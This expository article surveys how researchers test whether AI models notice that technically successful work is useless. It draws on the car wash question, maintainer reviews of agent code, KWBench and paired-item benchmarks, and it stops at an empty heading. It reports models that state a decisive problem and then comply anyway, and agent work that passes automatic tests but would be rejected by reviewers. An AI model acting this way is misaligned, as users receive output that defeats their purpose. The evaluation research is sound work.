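# Whether AI systems recognise when their technically successful work is useless, and how to test for it

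## What it means for a technically successful output to be useless

People mostly judge AI systems by whether an output matches the request or passes a set of checks. An output can do both and still be useless to the person who asked for it, sometimes because it doesn't account for a fact that the system would state correctly if asked. In the usual example, from February 2026, a user tells a chat assistant that they want to wash their car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. Many assistants recommended walking, which suits the distance but would leave the car at home.

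It is unclear who first asked AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits a Mastodon post of 15 February, which reported that four assistants all said "walk". But *1個問題玩死各大AI模型*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, credits an unnamed technology blogger and describes a trial that reporters in Shenzhen ran on 11 February. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), from the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, reports that a version on X had gone viral by 13 February. The assistants disagreed from the start. In Shenzhen, ChatGPT and Grok said walk, while the Chinese assistant Yuanbao answered that the car has to be present. Gemini made the same point in a Taiwanese trial by asking whether the user planned to wash the car by willpower.

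### The test of 53 models

The most detailed count comes from Opper, which sells developers a gateway to language models (the programs behind chat assistants). In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) used that gateway to put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field, with no other instructions.

On a single call, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Thirty-three never chose to drive, and the other 15 changed their answer from call to call. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten. The post recommends the kind of product Opper sells as a remedy, so its wider claims about business software deserve some caution. The count is easy to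 repeat, and Opper offers the data for download.

A model that errs 7% of the time would get ten calls in a row right about half the time, so a perfect score on ten calls does not show that a model is dependable. Google DeepMind has since built a test for this kind of consistency. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, it measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the leading model scored 92.4%.

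The data firm Rapidata put the same forced choice to about 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven of the 53 models chose "drive" more often than that over their ten calls. More than a quarter of the people chose to walk, which lends some support to the complaint that the question is a trick. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that complaint from social media, along with IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky's view that such puzzles test whether a model can work out what a user means. Walking fails the purpose the user gave for the trip, although it would make sense on other readings, such as going over to book an appointment.

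Another IBM researcher, Chris Hay, suggested that the models that fail are typically small or have extended "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version was never right, but the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was always wrong. Danilevsky also said that models have by now learned the viral question, but at most some have, since 37 of the 50 models in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated later poll, still chose walking.

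### Technical success and usefulness

An output is technically successful if it meets the explicit request or passes the checks set for it. For software, those checks are often unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code returns the expected results. An output is useful if it serves the user's purpose in asking for it. For example, a user who wants to clean their car might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. "Walk" is one of the two options and is sensible for that distance, so it succeeds in a thin technical sense, but it is useless to the user because the car has to be at the car wash.

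The car wash is a borderline example, because anyone marking the answers will mark "walk" as wrong. Clearer examples come from longer tasks, where the checks can differ more from the purpose of the work. Agents now do much of this work. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files or send messages. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next, often for many steps without a person watching.

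Researchers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An automatic grader usually scores large benchmarks. It may be a few lines of code that compare the chosen option with the right one, or a second language model with marking instructions. Either kind checks only what its author included. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, first graded answers to the car wash question by searching for the words "walk" and "drive". This grader marked responses that discussed both options as ambiguous, and recorded a pass rate of 0% under every set of instructions. With a grader that looked for an actual recommendation, the rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the instructions. Similarly, a grader will pass useless work if its checks leave out the user's purpose.

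Usefulness can also depend on what happens after delivery. Surge AI, a company that measures the performance of AI systems, built a test from simulated tax work, and AIオジイLab.'s *AIに聞いても答えが足りない。そもそも、何を聞けばいいか知ってるかいね？* (2026), a Japanese blog, gives a second-hand account of it. In one task, a client who left her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it now or next year. American law exempts part of the gain if the seller lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that both dates qualify, but in five attempts it never mentioned that she would lose the exemption if she sold after about the end of August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the deadline all five times. Astra's answer is adequate if the client sells on schedule, but she could lose a good deal of money if the sale is delayed.

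### Useless, failed, unfinished and misreported work

Useless work is easy to confuse with other kinds of bad work, and most existing studies measure one of those other kinds. If a user asks an agent to lay out 200 invitations to a 3 May reception and mentions that the printer will deliver them on 6 May, even a flawless layout is useless because the invitations will arrive after the reception.

| Result | What is wrong | In the example |
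|---|---|---|
| Useless | The output meets the request but does not serve its purpose | All 200 invitations are correct and will arrive three days after the reception |
| Failed | The output does not meet the request or fails its checks | The printer cannot open the file |
| Unfinished | Part of the requested work is missing | The file holds 80 invitations |
| Misreported | The agent's account of the work contradicts its own record | The agent claims to have checked 200 addresses, and its log shows 80 |

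These kinds can overlap. A false report, for example, can accompany work of any quality, including good work (a later section covers such reports). For testing, the important difference is where the evidence of the defect lies. An agent can find the failed file by trying to open it, the missing invitations by counting, and the false claim by reading its log. The file of 200 invitations contains no errors, so to see that they are useless, the agent has to compare the delivery date with the date of the reception and consider what invitations are for. An agent that reliably catches crashes and gaps may still miss this, so a good score on detecting failed or unfinished work is weak evidence that it can recognise useless work.

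### Five steps from knowing to acting

Between a decisive fact and a user who benefits from it lie five steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them:

1. It knows the fact that would make the output useless.
2. It applies the fact while working.
3. If it did not, it notices the defect in the finished output.
4. It tells the user.
5. It acts on what it noticed: it changes the output, stops, or asks before going on.

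"Knows" and "notices" are shorthand here for how a model responds under test, and imply nothing about awareness.

The car wash question depends on the fact that a car wash can only clean a car that is there. Models seem to have this fact. With no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly told the user to walk in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed that way, the model corrected itself in 19 of those trials. Jo's question nearly gives the answer away, so the result shows little more than that the model can use the fact once someone points to it.

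The model fails when it has to apply the fact without help. Wunderlich repeatedly found the same argument in wrong answers: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel. Supplying more information helped less than one might expect. In another of Jo's conditions, the instructions stated that the car was parked in the driveway at home, but Sonnet 4.5 still got only 6 of 20 trials right. Some answers applied only part of the fact. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

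The 53-model test could not show whether a model would notice the defect afterwards, because each call ended with the answer. Jo's follow-up question does not show this either, because it names the problem. Jo suggests a neutral "Are you sure?" as a better test. A tester could also give the model a chance to look over its answer, then see whether it makes a correction.

Some answers fall between warning the user and saying nothing. In Wunderlich's test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but then chose walking. In another undated Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.7 noted that driving would bring along the car the user wanted to wash, but also chose walking. Both answers mention the decisive fact only as an aside, which a hurried reader would not take as a warning that the advice defeats the purpose of the trip.

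Both models also failed to act on what they had written. The same failure occurs beyond this one riddle. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 everyday requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44.0% of them. The researchers had selected requests that trip models up, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that a model can recognise a problem and still fail to act on it across a large number of requests. This failure can do more harm in an agent than in a model that only gives advice, since the agent may go on to send the invitations to the printer.

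### Why each step needs its own test

A model that never notices that its work is useless and a model that notices but says nothing produce the same output. Wunderlich's data include a close example. Sonnet 4.5 wrote down the case for driving in its reasoning field but still answered "walk", as did a model that wrote only about fuel. Without the reasoning field, the two are indistinguishable, and a grader that reads only the chosen option gives both a zero. The tax case is similarly ambiguous, because we can't tell from Astra's five silent answers whether it overlooked the deadline or thought it not worth mentioning.

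The number of warnings a model gives does not show how often it notices that its work is useless. Two models could each produce 100 useless outputs and warn users about nine of them, even though one noticed the defect in 90 outputs and the other in only 10. These models need different fixes. The model that noticed 10 might improve with a separate review of its finished work. For the model that noticed 90, a review would add little unless somebody also asked what it found or trained it to volunteer the information.

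Reading the model's written reasoning helps up to a point, but that reasoning does not always determine the answer. On the single call, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the ten repeat calls, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

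Sonar's one correct answer also shows that correct answers need as much checking as wrong ones. A grader that reads only the final choice gives it full credit, although its argument did not rely on the need to have the car at the car wash. Li and colleagues raise the more general worry that a model may say "drive" because it treats driving as the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. Such a model would also tell someone to drive the 50 metres to buy a gift card.

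## Establishing that an output is useless to the user

A tester has to know that a model's work is useless before testing whether the model notices. Researchers have relied on the judgment of people who would use the work, on the judgment of experts in the subject, and on criteria set in advance for what counts as a ruinous mistake. The tester can't rely on the model under test or on checks the work has already passed.

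| Source of the verdict | Main cost | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| People who would use the work | Skilled reviewing time for every new batch of outputs | They may reject work that needs only small repairs |
| Criteria written in advance | Expert time to write them, but little to apply them | The author may misjudge the user's purpose or miss a mistake |
| Experts in the subject | Up to days of a specialist's time per output | Few outputs get a verdict, and experts disagree |

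### Review by the people who would use the work

Technical success and usefulness are easy to compare in software, because the same code can go through automatic tests and human review. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, a contributor submits a change as a "pull request". The project's maintainers then merge it or ask for revisions. A change that they never merge does nothing for the project, so their decision is a reasonable stand-in for usefulness.

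*Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two kinds of grading on 18 real tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The tasks came from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the tests, which came from the person who had originally done the work. It passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of ±19 percentage points because there were so few tasks.

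METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge as delivered. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the evidence about technically successful work comes from those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly implement the main function. The reviewers estimated that the four would take 26 minutes on average to fix, and at least 15 minutes each.

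Work that needs 26 minutes of repair can still be useful, since it may save the maintainer time if the task would otherwise take 1.3 hours. METR calls the repair times very rough because its own staff estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human version. It also warns that both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, that it picked tasks with many good tests, and that better tools or instructions might improve the basic agent it used.

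In March 2026, METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

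They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because maintainers had previously approved all of these changes, METR corrected for noise in the reviews by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, averaged over the five models, compared with about 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise. The grader seems to reject valid work only rarely. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this error in only one issue.

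Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two reasons come close to uselessness, because a change with poor style can still fix the bug. But style alone probably does not explain the gap between the maintainers' judgements and the automatic grader's. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the automatic grader gave them.

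METR does not claim that the models cannot pass review. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. The reviews were somewhat artificial, because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old.

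The two studies do not form a trend, because the earlier tasks were much harder. The human-written solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average in the earlier August sample and about 17 in the March one. Neither study asked the models to assess their own work, but a tester could compare the studies' verdicts on usefulness with a model's self-assessment.

The main drawback of this kind of review is that people have to repeat it for each new model's code, whereas anyone can rerun a set of tests in minutes. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly.

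### Criteria that name the ruinous mistake

A tester can instead gather most of the expert judgment once, by writing down what would make an output useless before any model attempts the task. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) does this for 223 professional tasks in areas such as company acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy, with 185 drawn from real incidents and 38 adapted from other benchmarks. The model gets the documents a professional would have and a request for an ordinary piece of work, with no hint that the obvious approach is wrong. The benchmark therefore measures whether the model recognises the problem unprompted while working, and does not ask it to assess the result afterwards.

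Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria in three groups of five. The mandatory criteria mostly test for the mistakes that would ruin the work. The "good-to-have" criteria reward thoroughness, and the "ideal" criteria reward the finer points that an experienced practitioner would add. An output that fails even one mandatory criterion scores zero, a rule that Maloo calls a gate. An output that passes all five gets:

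score = 0.40 + 0.35 × *g* + 0.25 × *i*

Here *g* is the share of good-to-have criteria the output meets, and *i* is the share of ideal criteria it meets. For example, an output that meets all the mandatory criteria, three of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.71. An output that meets all ten optional criteria but only four of the mandatory ones scores zero.

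In Maloo's most detailed case, a manager asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan, a formal document that sets out what an employee must achieve. The employee is a skilled senior engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues away. According to the case file, he alone looks after three critical systems, with little documentation, and he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. He says there that his last company tried to push him out too.

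A conventional plan might ask him to take part in code reviews and communicate more professionally. Maloo argues that this engineer is likely to sue again, and that such goals would not hold up in court. He could say that his colleagues refused to cooperate, or that "professionally" is a matter of opinion. The mandatory criteria follow from these predicted arguments:

1. Every goal depends only on the engineer's own actions.
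2. Every goal is objective, such as submitting a document by a given date.
3. Documenting the critical systems is a primary goal.
4. The response acknowledges the risk of a lawsuit and explains that the goals must create a defensible record.
5. No goal relies on peer reviews or a manager's subjective assessment.

All 16 models that Maloo tested scored zero on this task because they wrote conventional plans. Like the late invitations, such a plan can look fine on its own.

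Across the whole benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 61 of the 219 tasks with a valid result, or 27.9%. Its other 158 outputs scored zero but still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. Failed outputs from GPT-5.4 met 55%, and those from mid-ranked models met 40–50%. A grader that added up the criteria would have given many of these outputs a respectable mark. Maloo also claims that the models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, but that claim needs separate evidence.

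#### What a zero means

An output that scores zero on KWBench is not always useless. One mandatory criterion in each task checks for facts stated in the documents, so a model can score zero because it misread a figure. In the engineer's case, a response could contain five goals that the manager could use as they are and still score zero for not mentioning the lawsuit.

A deeper problem with the engineer's case is that the manager never states the purpose the criteria are based on. The manager asks only for goals, which, according to the case file, the legal department will review. Maloo infers that the plan is meant to prepare for a dismissal, but a manager who hoped to keep the engineer would want a different plan. A tester can avoid this dispute by stating the purpose in the task, as long as this doesn't give away the trap.

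The benchmark's methods also leave room for error. Maloo, the sole author, works for a company, Clio AI. At least three language models drafted the criteria for each task, and he chose among them. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, but no human experts attempted the tasks, so we don't know how often a good professional would pass the gate. The judge is another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which sees one criterion at a time, and Maloo reports no comparison with human graders. He ran each model three times and reported only the best run, although the best and worst runs typically differed by one to three percentage points.

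The pass rates by category need particular care because no single model could have achieved them all. Maloo gives 64% for the 33 tasks that call for judgment under pressure and between 50% and 75% for categories of more routine professional work, which contain 105 tasks. A model with these rates would have solved at least 74 tasks, or 33% of the benchmark, before counting the remaining 85 tasks, but the best model solved only 27.9% overall.

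The category rates seem to count a task as solved if any of the top eight models solved it. Together, those models solved 113 of the 223 tasks (50.7%), which is close to what the category rates add up to. Maloo labels the chart "top 8 models" but never states this rule. The rule also doesn't fit the chart's 39% rate for tasks about advisers with conflicting interests, because elsewhere he reports a rate of 50% on that category for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. He may have grouped the tasks differently in the two places. Either way, the category rates do not show how often a typical model succeeds.

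### Expert judgment in research

A research result can be correct without answering the question that somebody wanted answered, and it may take a specialist to notice. The clearest figures come from mathematics. The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 run of Aletheia, an agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open.

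Aletheia's own checking step reduced the 700 answers to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not address what Erdős had meant to ask, and many of those 50 solved a trivial version of the problem. These 50 are a clearer case of useless work than anything in the software studies, because their mathematics was valid.

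The answers don't show that Aletheia overlooked something it knew, however. Feng and colleagues trace most of the misreadings to technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meaning it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. Anyone using these answers to test recognition would first have to check that the model had the decisive fact.

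Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, shows that the proof establishes the statement it was given, but that statement may be wrong, as it was for Problem 75. Aletheia correctly answered the version in the database, which matched one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told the researchers that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper but stated it correctly in two others.

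Expert judgment was also slow. Feng and colleagues found that checking the proofs took less effort than working out whether they addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published a solution. As that work went on, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four. For the other nine of the 13 good answers, the existing literature already contained a solution. Those nine might help a reader who wants to know the answer, but not one who wants a new result, so whether they are useless still depends on the user's purpose.

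These figures describe one system in late 2025 and should not be taken as representative of current ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) reports that a current AI system can solve open problems of mathematical interest without human help. The test used 68 Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. Choosing problems this way partly settles whether a solution would be useful before the system starts, but experts still have to understand the solutions before mathematics benefits much from them.

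#### Research papers graded by the people who asked the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied expert judgment to whole research projects. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each paper, but not the paper. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

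They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. But the experiments relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets that could not support the conclusions. In one project, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

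The graders found a few minor results in the papers interesting, and both papers exceeded the page limit in the agent's instructions. The study shows that competent engineering can produce research that fails its main purpose, but it is not a clean example of completely useless work that passes every check.

The graders also had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the evaluation's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The agent had to submit a paper, so it could not simply report that it had no worthwhile answer. The evaluation covered only two research questions, so the result may not hold for other kinds of research. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in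 a different agent program, showed many of the same weaknesses.

Expert reviews take a long time, so it would be convenient to use AI reviewers instead, but the two projects give mixed evidence on whether this would work. The agents' own review program never accepted a draft and found many of the faults the experts later raised, although it was more lenient than the experts and usually returned a "weak reject". An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Since both final papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the agents' program recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

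### When human graders disagree

Human graders also disagree sometimes. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth objected to a step whose only justification was a reference to "standard comparison theorems". Feng and colleagues could not resolve the disagreement, so their paper used an answer from a different run.

Larger comparisons show the same problem. NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the two committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down about half of the papers that got in. Software maintainers seem to disagree mainly about the finishing touches. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to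 being mergeable.

A correction like METR's can make an average fairer, but it cannot identify which individual verdicts were wrong. A test of recognition depends on those individual verdicts, because each one serves as the answer key for one output. If graders wrongly label 10% of the outputs, a model that judges every output correctly will score only 90%, because its correct judgments on the mislabelled outputs will be counted as mistakes.

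The simplest protection is to have at least two people grade each output separately, without knowing who or what produced it, and to include some outputs that are known to be useful. The tester can then keep only the outputs the graders agree on. But these will be clearer cases than much real work, so a model may do better on the test than it would in practice. The tester should report how many outputs they removed, to show how large this effect might be.

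## Establishing that the model knew the relevant facts

Once a tester knows that an output is useless, the next step is to find out whether the model lacked the decisive fact or had it and failed to use it. Better documents or a search tool can supply a missing fact, but they do little to help a model that already has it.

### The knowledge check

A knowledge check is a separate question that tests whether the model knows the fact that makes its output useless. The tester should ask it in a fresh session. If the question comes before the task in the same session, it reminds the model of the fact. If it comes afterwards, the model can see its own work and may answer in a way that fits what it did.

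The question also should not contain the answer. A model that agrees with almost anything would say yes to "Does my car have to be at the car wash?" and pass. To answer "What do I need to have with me at a car wash?", the model has to supply the fact itself.

For some tasks, the tester needs more than one question to check what the model knew. For example, to see that the late invitations are useless, a model must know the two dates in the user's message and that guests need an invitation before the event. The tester can ask when guests should receive an invitation in one session, then paste the user's message into another and ask for the dates. A model that gets a date wrong has misread the message, which is a different problem from failing to see what the dates imply.

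The tester then keeps only the items that the model passes, ideally on several calls, since one right answer may be luck. Two models may pass different items, so a comparison between them should use only the items that both passed.

### Claims that models already had the knowledge

Maloo claims that models can explain the concepts they fail to apply in KWBench. In one task, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found rises by 316%. Every model praised the scheme. None pointed out that in 67% of cases the finder had written the code, which suggests that developers were planting bugs to collect the payments. Maloo thinks the models know how incentives can backfire but failed to use that knowledge here.

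He may be right, but the paper asserts this without reporting a systematic check. The main text gives no list of direct questions, no pass rates, and no count of the failed tasks on which a model knew the decisive fact. Maloo also acknowledges that he did not run the tasks with explicit hints. Doing so would help show whether models fail to recognise the problem or cannot solve it even when told about it.

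Asking for a definition would be a weak check, because a model might recite the textbook account of perverse incentives without knowing how developers could rig a bug bounty. A better check would be to ask, in a fresh session, how developers might respond if their employer paid them for each bug they found in their own code. KWBench's low scores are good evidence that models miss such problems unprompted, but they don't show how often the models had the knowledge to catch them.

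Wu and colleagues ran a check on part of their benchmark of impossible requests. For each of four models, they collected the requests that the model had recognised as impossible but gone along with anyway. They then removed the task, stated the impossibility in one sentence, and asked the model whether the statement was true and why. The models answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases.

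This check is too easy, because the question states the fact and the model only has to agree and give a reason. It was also run only on cases where the models had already mentioned the problem in their answers. For DeepSeek-R1, it covered the 16.1% of requests where the model noticed the problem and complied, but not the 59.7% counted as outright failures. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the wording of the task suppresses it. That seems likely for facts as simple as water running out of a slotted spoon, but the experiment doesn't establish it for requests where a model didn't notice the problem.

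### Paired items

A knowledge check helps interpret wrong answers, but it can't show whether the model used the fact to reach a right answer. A model might say "drive" out of caution, or because it learned the answer to the viral question during training.

Li and colleagues deal with this by using paired items, two versions of a task that differ in one fact. In one pair, a user has to move a couch a short distance. A couch is too heavy to carry on foot, so the right choice is to drive. The other version replaces "couch" with "lamp", and walking becomes the better choice. A model can respond to the pair in four ways:

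| Answer for the couch | Answer for the lamp | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The choice follows the fact |
| Drive | Drive | The model applies the fact where it does not hold |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the fact |
| Walk | Drive | The choice changes in the wrong direction |

A test that used only the couch would give full marks to a model that always drives. To separate that model from one that responds to the weight of the object, Li and colleagues calculate selectivity:

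selectivity = *a* − *r*

*a* is how often the model makes the constrained choice (driving, in this pair) when the fact holds, and *r* is how often it makes that choice after the tester removes the fact. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always walks scores 0 − 0 = 0.

On the 100 pairs in the study's main benchmark, GPT-5.4 made the constrained choice 91.6% of the time when the fact held and 30.6% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, is 0.610.

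The same figures show how an ordinary accuracy score can mislead. GPT-5.4 was right on 91.6% of the versions where the fact held and 69.4% of the versions where it did not, which averages 80.5%. A test with only the first kind of item would have overstated its accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. In general, the overstatement is half the difference between the two error rates:

overstatement = ½ × [*r* − (1 − *a*)]

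For GPT-5.4 this is half the difference between 30.6% and 8.4%, or 11.1 percentage points. Testing only items where the fact holds therefore overstates the performance of any model that is more likely to apply a fact that doesn't hold than to miss one that does.

### How far the hidden fact moves the decision

In the most tightly controlled of their three kinds of test, Li and colleagues asked seven open-weight models whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can read the probability a model gives to each possible next word. The researchers repeated the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

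Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, as a model would if the need for the car determined its choice. The other six models favoured walking short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both trips, but it was weaker at every distance for the car wash.

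Qwen3.5-27B is a typical case. For coffee 10 metres away, it rated "walk" about 450 times as likely as "drive". For a car wash at the same distance, the ratio was about 11. The purpose of the trip had a large effect, but not large enough to change the answer. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it rated "walk" only about 2.5 times as likely as "drive", so a modest shift was enough to change its answer to driving.

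Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden fact influences the decision but does not determine it. They found the same pattern for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre shop is a doubtful case because the correct answer in their key is to drive there on a flat tyre, which they elsewhere list as an example of a plan that breaks a precondition.

Models can get such questions right. In one test, a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, and five of six models rejected it at every price. The price still affected how strongly they preferred the right option, but the hidden fact outweighed it. The method reads the probabilities before the model has written anything, so it shows the model's immediate leaning. A model that reasons before answering might do better.

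#### The 500-prompt test

To see how widely models miss hidden facts, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and gave them to 14 models, ten times each. A hidden fact rules out the tempting choice in 142 of the basic scenarios, and the models answered these correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when an object had to be present at the destination, answering 61.5% correctly, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of hidden fact.

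The set also contains rewrites without the hidden fact, but they match the originals poorly. One scenario changes from washing a car before a road trip to buying a gift card for a friend's birthday, so a different answer could have several causes. Of the 100 rewrites the researchers audited, only four were close enough to the original to count as minimal pairs. The 500 prompts are therefore better evidence of how often models miss a hidden fact than of whether their correct answers depend on it.

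#### CORE-100

For their third test, CORE-100, Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios as pairs of versions that differed in one fact. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario stayed in only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action for each version, and if two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred scenarios passed, and the researchers finalised each batch before testing any models on it.

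The car wash scenario was excluded because it failed validation even after a rewrite. The researchers do not say which requirement it missed. The raters may have disagreed about it, as the people in Rapidata's poll did.

Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The table shows the pooled results beside those from the 500-prompt test.

| Kind of hidden fact | Example | Correct in the 500-prompt test | Constrained choice in CORE-100, fact holds | Constrained choice in CORE-100, fact removed |
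|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | The petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Apart from presence, the models rarely missed something that was true. All ten more often made the opposite error of acting on something false, at rates between 12% and 39%, compared with 10% for the human raters. The human rate somewhat understates human error because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

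Models still did poorly when a task required an object to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

The grader can also spoil a paired test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 responses whose correct marks they already knew. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the right answer and the response. When they also described the hidden fact from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct responses to the altered versions as wrong. Each version therefore needs its own marking instructions.

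### Salience as an explanation

Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to "salience bias", in which prominent details such as distances and prices lead the model to start calculating and overlook an unstated condition that makes the calculation pointless. In their benchmark, models did worse on requests that contained more numbers, and this held within each of the four kinds of impossible request. These requests may also differ in other ways, however, so the pattern alone does not show that the numbers caused the failures.

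Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the strength of the misleading cue within the same scenario. For example, a car wash was "literally 50 meters" away in the strong version and about two miles away in the weak one. In 19 scenarios from the 500-prompt test, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. The distance tests support this finding, as hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, while hiding the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects.

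Some of the apparent difficulty with presence may also come from the salience of the distracting cue rather than from the kind of fact involved. Many of the presence questions use nearness, which was the most misleading cue in the 500-prompt test, and none use a low price.

The explanation fits less well when a model notices the problem and complies anyway. The model's answer already mentions the unstated condition, so the model can hardly have overlooked it. Maloo suggests that training rewards models for being agreeable and following instructions, which might explain such cases, but he did not test this.

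### Hints and instructions

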